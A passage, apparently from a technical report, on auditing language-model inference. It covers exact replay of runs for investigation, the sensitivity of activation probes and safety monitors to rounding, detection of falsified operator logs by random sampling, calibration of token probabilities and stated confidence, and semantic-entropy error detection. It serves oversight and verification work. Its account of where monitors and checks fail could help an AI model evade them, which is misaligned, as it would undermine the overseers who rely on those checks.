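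In bfloat16, changing the batch size shifted the hidden states at the prompt by about 1% in the two larger models and 0.5% in Gemma. This changed 0.14% of the probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of the first generated tokens, and by the 20th token 25% of the examples had different tokens in the two runs. Khatri attributes this to the probe choosing between two options, usually well away from the boundary, while the model chooses among some 100,000 tokens, and the top candidates are often nearly tied. In float16, which rounds about eight times more finely than bfloat16, only 3.6% of examples differed by the 20th token. In float32, changing only the batch size changed none of the generated tokens and none of the 201,960 probe verdicts. But float32 weights take up twice as much memory as 16-bit weights, and those of the two 8-billion-parameter models did not fit on the GPU Khatri used for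 the other runs.

Average accuracy does not show most of these changes. At the 20th token, it moved by only 0.31 points while 2.76% of individual verdicts changed, because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An operator who checks only a monitor's accuracy could miss that it now flags different people.

Khatri concludes that the probe is robust even though its input isn't. This seems to overstate the robustness of probes that read generated tokens. Whether a review is positive doesn't depend on what the model writes after it, so whenever the probe's classification changed, one of the two classifications was wrong. But when a probe assesses the model's own answer, both classifications may be right, because the two answers may differ in quality.

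The figures may also be too low for a commercial service, because busy servers often use batches larger than 16 and both tasks were easy. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder material and operators set them to raise few false alarms.

An investigator replaying a run must not let the model write its answer again, because the probe might then be applied to an answer that nobody received.

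### When a second run matches to the last bit

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted one country to be able to check another's claims about its AI computation under an agreement to restrain AI development. An approximate match would leave room for cheating, so Cankaya looked for conditions under which a second run matches the first exactly.

The tests used unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's software on rented NVIDIA GPUs, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when Cankaya fixed the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the way the model was divided among GPUs, and the batch size. Switching to another GPU of the same type made no difference, and A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results. For vLLM, Cankaya compared only logprobs, which provide indirect evidence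 that the hidden states matched. For Hugging Face's software, Cankaya also compared internal vectors.

The exception was a group of kernels that use atomic additions, which let several cores add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found them in some software for models whose weights are stored as small integers. Qwen3-8B, compressed with GPTQ, gave identical results with one vLLM kernel but varying results with another that used atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with four-bit weights, varied for the same reason. An operator can check for this variation by sending one prompt several times at a fixed batch size and comparing the logprobs.

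Most of the conditions stay the same for weeks, so the operator needs to record them only once. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one integer per forward pass (one run through all the layers). In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the results of prefill once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

If a server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, one integer isn't enough, and the log also needs the phase and length of each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) shows why with an example of chunked prefill. Two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive at a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt had been shorter, the server would have cut the second one at a different point and might have added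 its numbers in a different order.

### How to carry out a replay

A replay begins with what the operator saves while the system is running:

1. For each server configuration, the operator keeps the exact weights, the GPU type, the division of the model among GPUs, and a copy of the installed software, including any custom kernels.
2. For each request, the operator keeps the token identifiers of everything the model read and wrote, including hidden instructions and the results of tool calls. Identifiers are safer than text because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.
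3. For each forward pass, the operator keeps the batch size and, where needed, the phase and length of every request in the batch.
4. As a check, the operator keeps a hash of one hidden state. A hash is a short code, often 32 bytes, that comes out differently if even one bit of the data differs. Cankaya suggests using the state after the last layer at the last token of a long sequence, because it depends on nearly all the computation before it.

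To replay the request, the investigator restores the configuration and runs the model on the recorded prompt. At each decode step, the investigator supplies the recorded token instead of the one the model would choose. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps the text the same even if a rounding difference would have changed the model's choice.

An exact match also requires the same sequence of prefill and decode steps. Processing the whole conversation as one long prompt is faster, but the kernels then receive data in different shapes and may round differently. The investigator must also recreate the batch size, though probably not the other users' text. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never affected the result, so placeholder text of the right length should work. Mixture-of-experts models need a separate check because they send each token to a few of many subnetworks.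 The other requests' content determines how many tokens each subnetwork receives, which could affect the choice of kernel.

Finally, the investigator computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the investigator can read any hidden state from the replay as if the operator had saved it at the time. Because hooks can change the rounding, the investigator should check the hash with the hooks in place.

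A hash mismatch shows only that something was different, since a single changed bit and a completely wrong model both produce a mismatch. Stored logprobs show how large the difference is. Statistical checks such as DiFR tolerate small rounding differences, but a small deliberate change could pass as rounding.

A matching hash is strong evidence that the model ran correctly, because a second GPU would be very unlikely to repeat an error caused by a transient hardware fault. It doesn't rule out a software bug, which would occur in both runs. Nor is it evidence for the other three claims, because a perfect replay reproduces wrong answers too.

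The operator could also falsify the log. Cankaya proposes that an outside verifier recompute a random sample of records. If a fraction p of them are false and the verifier checks k, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance of detection is 96%. The formula assumes 3,200 independent draws, but Cankaya's cost estimate is based on drawing the records as 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified whole batches, there would be only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would drop to about 5%. Drawing single requests from many different batches would avoid this, but an exact replay would then have to recreate many more batches.

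### What replay costs compared with storage

For Llama-3.1-70B, the replay record of a 1,000-token request takes at most about 8 KB: 4 KB for the token identifiers, up to 4 KB for the batch sizes, and 32 bytes for the hash. A million such requests a day would need about 8 GB, compared with 1.31 PB for storing their hidden states. The operator also has to keep the weights, which take 140 GB at two bytes each, about as much as the hidden states of 107 requests.

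The computation also takes little GPU time if investigators need only a few records. A common estimate, which Cankaya also uses, is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 140 trillion for this request. Gond and colleagues measured up to 527 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication on an H100, and at that rate the work would take about a quarter of a second. They describe prefill as typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than decode, so an exact replay of a long answer will probably take between a few seconds and a few minutes of GPU time.

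Keeping the old configuration working may cost more than either, because the operator needs the right GPUs or something that behaves exactly like them. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. For a 4,000-token sequence, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in the attention part of one layer of Qwen3-4B. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. It also can't imitate the proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's library sometimes uses for short inputs on H100-generation GPUs.

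### Serving with batch-invariant kernels

An operator can avoid logging batch sizes by using kernels whose results don't depend on them. These batch-invariant kernels must add each token's numbers in a fixed order. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the sum into four parts of 250 to keep idle cores busy, and use a different number of parts when the server has more work. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the part size fixed. If that size is 256, it always splits the sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

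Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B, standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a later version with improved attention took 42 seconds. LMSYS, which develops SGLang, built on these kernels and reported that jobs took 34% longer on average. In its 50-trial tests, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode produced the same output in all 50 trials.

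Gond and colleagues measured a similar loss in SGLang. Throughput fell by 24–36%, so a job takes 32–56% longer. They also found that one request for a reproducible answer can slow down all the others, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. With 11 requests running normally, the server generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the rate fell to 415.

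LLM-42 does the extra work of making output reproducible only for requests that need it. It generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels and holds them back from the user. Every few dozen tokens, it processes that stretch again in a pass of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens agree, LLM-42 releases them. If they don't, it keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the checking pass and continues from there. It also replaces the KV cache entries with those from the checking pass, since matching tokens can still have slightly different internal values.

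In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second. When every request needed a reproducible answer, it recomputed at most 10.97% of tokens across eight workloads. Gond and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B, so the figure may differ for larger models. Anyone recording hidden states on such a system should take them from the checking pass, because states from the fast pass still depend on the batch size.

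Support for batch-invariant serving is growing but uneven. In vLLM 0.17.0, it required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or newer, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Later vLLM documentation adds the A100 generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware. In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or models split among more than two GPUs. DeepSeek has gone further, according to Cankaya, who cites the company's technical report on its mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V4. In that report, DeepSeek claims to have a full set of batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead.

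Operators should test the batch-invariance setting on their own machines before relying on it. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first implementation on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. More recently, monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that compares two ways of generating the same answer. The answers should always match when batch invariance is on, but they sometimes differed on L4 GPUs.

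An operator who expects to investigate a few incidents a year would probably do better to log batch sizes and keep the fast kernels. Batch-invariant kernels make more sense for a service that must give the same answer to the same question, or whose logs people replay every day.

### Where replay fails

Replaying a request requires the model's weights, so only the provider can do it for a closed model. Once the provider retires the model, customers can no longer ask it the same question. The provider can still investigate if it has archived the weights and software, but a customer who may need evidence years later should have a contract that requires the provider to keep them.

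If the old software or GPUs are gone, an approximate replay may still be useful. Khatri's probes almost never classified the same text differently when the hidden states changed by about 1%. But the CUDA update in Cankaya's test changed hidden states by as much as 5%, so an investigator should first test the probe on old cases with stored scores. An approximate replay is much weaker evidence than an exact one that the original run executed correctly, since the investigator can't tell a small fault in that run from a difference between the two systems.

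At temperatures above zero, the server uses random numbers to choose each token, but the investigator already has the chosen tokens and can recover the hidden states without the random seed. The investigator needs the seed to check that the server drew those tokens from the model's probabilities and that nobody substituted others. SGLang lets the user set a seed for each request and computes the random numbers from it, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. In many other samplers, all the requests in a batch share one stream of random numbers, so a seed for the whole server may not be enough to reconstruct one request's draws.

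Privacy rules can also limit how long replay is possible. If an operator deletes a user's prompt after 30 days, it can't regenerate the prompt's hidden states from then on.

A run that used tools is hard to reproduce if the log contains the tool requests but not the results. Suppose an agent searched the web for a company's share price and then placed an order. If the operator saved the search result, the investigator can feed it back to the model and recover the states that preceded the order. If the log has only the search query, a new search will return today's price, and the model will be reacting to information it didn't have at the time. The investigator should also disconnect the tools during the replay, or the agent may place the order again.

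## Token probabilities and stated confidence

A customer of a hosted model can't replay it, but may still have two records of its confidence: the probabilities of the tokens it generated, and any confidence it stated in words. Both are easy to collect. Neither directly measures whether an answer is true, and both are usually too high in models trained to follow instructions.

### The formulas

The token measures all start from the softmax probabilities pᵢ, which the model computes from the logits z at temperature T:

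Logprob of token i: ln pᵢ = zᵢ / T − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Entropy: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Margin, the gap between the top two tokens: p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎, or z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

Length-normalised probability of an N-token answer: p̄ = exp[(1/N) Σₜ ln pₜ]

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Definitions of the margin vary. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract logits in *The Alignment Paradox*, while Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) subtract probabilities in *HACK*. In the treaty example, with logits of 9, 4 and 2, the margin is 5 by the first definition and 0.99 by the second.

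The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested a method that multiplies together the confidence scores of an answer's tokens. On long scientific answers, the method's scores fell to nearly zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

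Length normalisation uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, but this can hide a low-probability token among high-probability ones. Suppose a name takes four tokens, the first with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 1 because they only complete the name. The product is 0.5, but the length-normalised probability is 0.84. A ten-token answer can pass a cutoff of 0.95 even if its first token had a probability of 0.60, provided the other tokens had probabilities close to 1.

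### Doubt about a word and doubt about a fact

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris". If the two openings are equally likely, the entropy of the first token is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69 nats

and the margin is zero, although both answers are right. A model split evenly between "1492" and "1494" has exactly the same entropy and margin. Someone who has only the numbers can't tell these cases apart, so the log should include the text of the leading alternatives.

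Measuring a model's uncertainty about a fact would require adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that have the same meaning. There are too many wordings to list, so researchers sample several answers and group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this can inflate the probability of the answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from the uncertainty that remains after a particular chain of reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the treaty dates from 1492", the model will almost certainly repeat "1492" in its answer. The answer token then has a probability close to 1, even if another date was equally likely when the model first wrote "1492". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason answer probabilities were inflated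 in the reasoning model they trained.

### What to log beside a probability

A logged probability is hard to interpret without the temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 in the treaty example lowers the probability of "1492" from 0.992 to 0.90 without changing the logits.

Many servers also truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the others and rescales. With p set to 0.9, only "1492" remains, so its probability becomes 1 and the entropy becomes 0. Setting the temperature to zero has the same effect at every token position. The log therefore has to include whether the software recorded the values before or after these adjustments. Values recorded before them are more useful because they keep the differences that the adjustments remove.

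Software often returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include the answer. Müller and colleagues left the base version of Gemma 3 27B out of one experiment because none of the answer letters A to D appeared in the top 20. For the other models, they restricted the output to those letters and rescaled the probabilities. Rescaling can make a weak preference look strong. If "A" has a probability of 0.03, "B" has 0.01 and the other letters have almost none, rescaling raises "A" to about 0.75.

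The log also has to mark which tokens contain the answer. Chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work showing that first-token probabilities in these models match accuracy poorly. Averaging over the whole reply doesn't help much, since most of its tokens are grammar and filler. For the treaty question, the useful tokens are the date. For an agent making a payment, they are probably the amount and the recipient.

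An entropy cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, recorded four small models answering TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The 90th percentile of token entropy was 0.018 nats in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1.571 nats in Llama-3.2-1B. A cutoff of 1 nat would therefore flag tokens much more often in the Llama model than in the DeepSeek model, regardless of how accurate each model was.

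### Calibration before and after post-training

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

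A base model, which has learned only to predict text, tends to be well calibrated on short answers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training, which searches for changes that reduce the model's loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% to its preferred answer on a group of two-option questions and is right on 60% of them. Its average training loss on these questions is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The rest of their argument relies on proofs of weaker statements and on experiments. In the experiments, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence but not when they reasoned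 first.

Developers then put a base model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this had worsened GPT-4's calibration. More recent measurements on open models mostly show the same effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ECE was 0.04–0.10 for the base versions and 0.11–0.42 for the tuned versions in their normal chat format. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027 to ECE.

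Müller and colleagues describe a problem they call polarization, which is worse than overconfidence. On each question, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, so their confidence hardly varies. ECE can miss this, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can still be well calibrated. If answers scored at 0.95 are right 75% of the time, an operator can correct the overconfidence by reading 0.95 as 75%, but no such adjustment can separate answers that all have the same score.

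Among the reasoning models Müller and colleagues tested, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral had polarized probabilities, but the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models did not. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, which may have kept their probabilities spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but they could not test this because the developers don't disclose those methods. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in models that read images. In one case the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200, although for Gemma 3 4B it fell from 0.301 to 0.161 on a pet-recognition test.

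An operator therefore has to measure calibration for the exact model and task. Outsiders can't do this for the strongest closed models because their providers withhold logprobs.

### Confidence stated in words

Anyone with access to a model can ask it how likely its answer is to be right. The reply is generated text, so it uses some extra tokens and may not match the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens.

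Müller and colleagues collected stated confidence for 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Most models used only a few values, nearly all high, and in the instruction-tuned models these values were unrelated to accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly gpt-oss on the hardest questions. Müller and colleagues also tested P(True), a hybrid method in which they asked the model whether its answer was true and read the probability of the reply. It failed in much the same way, because polarization affects that probability too.

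Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message reduces overconfidence without retraining. An operator also has to log the exact wording and layout of the confidence question, since the layout alone can change the score by more than 20 points.

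In the same study, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.41–0.71 for tuned models in the chat format, much worse than the 0.11–0.42 for token probabilities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately. A model can give 90% for all four, while the options' token probabilities must add up to 1. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models. In agent tests, Rabanser and colleagues also found better-calibrated stated confidence in recent models. None of these results justifies trusting the stated confidence of an untested model.

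The two signals can also conflict on the same answers. Damani and colleagues trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics problems the figures were 0.47 and 0.52, so neither signal was useful. When the signals conflict, an operator should follow the one that ranked answers better on similar questions, which requires having logged both.

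### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A reward for right answers alone encourages guessing, because a wrong guess earns no less than an admission of ignorance. Damani and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

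R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Not every calibration penalty favors the likeliest answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0.

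Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA examples, removing some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. They tested the results on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
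| Ordinary training, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely changed HotpotQA accuracy, which was 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without this analysis, using 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

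Sisodia suggests using calibrated confidence to route work, sending an answer with a confidence of 0.3 to a human reviewer or a stronger model. How well this works depends on how closely the incoming questions resemble the training questions. On the other six sets, RLCR's stated confidence was off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Damani and colleagues tested only one model, which was small.

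### Ranking answers by token probability

Token probabilities can be useful even when they are poorly calibrated, because an overconfident model can still assign higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Logging them adds little overhead, since the model computes them anyway and each takes a few bytes to store. They also come from the run that produced the answer, while resampling shows what the model does on other runs.

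Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models about 22,000 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 54% of them. It was wrong on 69% of the answers with a length-normalised probability below 0.95, but on only 11% of those at or above it. Sorting answers this way would help an operator a lot in choosing which to check first. Simhi and colleagues also found that right answers had higher certainty than wrong ones wherever they set the cutoff. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier for the purpose, which requires running a second model, but on HotpotQA it had a lower AUROC than answer-token probability.

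Token probabilities seem most useful for short factual answers. Müller and colleagues found much larger calibration errors on multi-step reasoning problems than on factual recall.

### Confident errors

The 11% of wrong answers in that top group are confident errors, which are much more common after post-training. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the five base models gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.95 on 0.2–0.5% of all questions, and their instruction-tuned versions did so on 2.5–9.3%. Among all answers with a probability that high, the share that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 10–26%.

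These rates are high partly because the questions were hard. Huang and colleagues report that confident errors increased 10 to 35 times, but the size of the increase is less certain than its direction because their counts vary between experiments. The base version of Qwen3-8B, for example, made 50 confident errors in one comparison and 92 in another on the same number of questions. The researchers also attribute most of the increase to the model's weights, but the chat format seems to matter just as much. Removing it cut confident errors from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B.

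A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts in natural ways until it made a mistake. Between 9% and 43% of these mistakes had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their false answers were usually less confident than their correct ones, but in many settings the confidence was still high.

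No cutoff can separate right and wrong answers that have the same score. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B gave 1,366 wrong answers and 4,133 right ones with a probability of at least 0.95. Flagging every answer below 0.95 would miss all 1,366 of those errors and flag the model's other 5,125 right answers, 55% of all its right answers. A higher cutoff would catch some of the confident errors but flag even more right answers. If the highest-scoring answer were wrong, any cutoff that caught every error would also flag every right answer.

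Huang and colleagues tested an entropy cutoff on Llama-3-8B that kept 97% of the right answers but removed only 16 of 324 confident errors. They had selected those errors for their high probability, which partly explains the result, so it doesn't show how many ordinary errors the cutoff would catch. Still, an operator who can tolerate few false alarms will miss nearly all the confident errors. Catching them requires information from elsewhere, such as an outside source or possibly the hidden states.

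Cleaner training data would probably not remove the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce plausible false statements even if the data contained no errors. Huang and colleagues blame a later stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If Δ is how far training has already shifted the model towards the preferred response, the slope of the DPO loss is

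dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which is always above zero. The slope never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even when the model has no factual basis for preferring either response.

Huang and colleagues therefore capped the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, the figures were 1,630 and 1,591, so the cap helps mainly when training is long. Even with the cap, the model was confidently wrong on 7% of the questions after eight passes.

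## Measuring stability by repeated runs and change across layers

An answer is stable if it would have stayed the same had the server drawn different random numbers or the user worded the question another way. A record of one run can't show this directly. The logprob of a one-token answer shows how likely the model is to give that answer again when resampled, but not whether rewording the question would change it. For a long answer, the log has probabilities only along the path the model took. Running the model again tests stability directly, and researchers have also tried to predict the result from the hidden states of a single run.

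### Resampling and rewording

To resample, an operator submits the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and compares the answers. At temperature zero, the runs would differ only through rounding, so comparing them would reveal little. A reasoning model must regenerate its reasoning on each run, because the completed reasoning nearly fixes the answer. To test the effect of wording, the operator runs several versions of the question that have the same right answer and contain no extra hints.

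Resampling and rewording the question can give different results. The confident errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) hardly varied in meaning between samples, so resampling would not flag them. Rewording the question might, because the models had the correct knowledge.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses rewording to classify errors. If a model gets the original question wrong but at least one rewording right, the error is a "semantic illusion". If it gives a wrong answer to every version and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation". A semantic illusion doesn't show that the model knows the answer, because a model that guessed at random among four options each time would get at least one of ten rewordings right 94% of the time. It is therefore better to log how many versions produced each answer. In live use, only that count is available to an operator,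 because nobody yet knows which answer is right.

### How semantic entropy works

A word-for-word comparison would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring entropy over meanings. Their method extends a 2023 conference paper by three of the same researchers:

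1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1 that they graded as the model's actual answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group.
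3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of samples in the group. Another version uses the answers' token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well. The simple version needs only text, so customers can use it on closed models that don't return logprobs.

Suppose a model answers the treaty question ten times, giving 1494 seven times, 1492 twice and 1529 once. The semantic entropy is

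−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

The maximum entropy for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, when every answer has a different meaning. If all ten answers are 1494, they form one group and the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if all ten are 1492, even though that answer is wrong.

Ten samples are a small test, even of stability. If a model has a 10% chance of giving a different answer on each run, all ten samples will still agree 35% of the time. The results also depend on the sampling temperature. Simhi and colleagues found that Mistral models gave more high-certainty wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

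The grouping step can also go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The method counted these as two meanings and reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

The samples may also agree with each other but not with the answer the user received. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes cases in which the answer generated at temperature 0.1 was wrong while the samples at temperature 1 were right and hardly varied. An operator who logs only the entropy would miss this, so they should also record which group contains the delivered answer.

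Longer texts need more preparation, because two samples of a biography may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies across each claim's questions.

### How well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method takes 5 to 10 times as much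 computation as an ordinary answer. An operator could limit this by resampling only before consequential actions, such as payments.

Later tests gave very different results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied the method to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, using five samples per question. *BEACON* (2026) used semantic entropy as a baseline for the competing detector it proposes.

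In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each question a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished self-consistent errors from right answers, and did the same for the other errors.

| Test | Errors included | AUROC of semantic entropy |
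|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, five question sets | All | 0.79 |
| Phillips and colleagues, trivia | All | 0.75–0.88 |
| *BEACON*, its own benchmark | All | 0.60 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, TruthfulQA | All | 0.58 |
| Tan and colleagues, science and trivia | Only those that varied | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tan and colleagues, science and trivia | Only those that repeated | 0.36–0.54 |

The figures in the last row are low partly because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. A wrong answer that never varied over 15 samples has an entropy close to zero, while some right answers vary, so wrong answers can look more reliable than right ones. Still, the last two rows probably explain much of the spread in the others. Semantic entropy works well when most errors vary between samples and poorly when most of them repeat. On TruthfulQA, its average was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060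 for right ones, a small difference.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations, and excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them in training. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense.

Repeated errors seem to be common. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that repeated with the same meaning were wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* gives the example "What is a third divided by a half?" The model read "a third" as 3 and repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 to get 6, with a semantic entropy of 0.0. The right answer is two-thirds. That paper also found that some apparent repeated errors were mistakes in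 the answer key or the grading, so the true share may be lower than reported.

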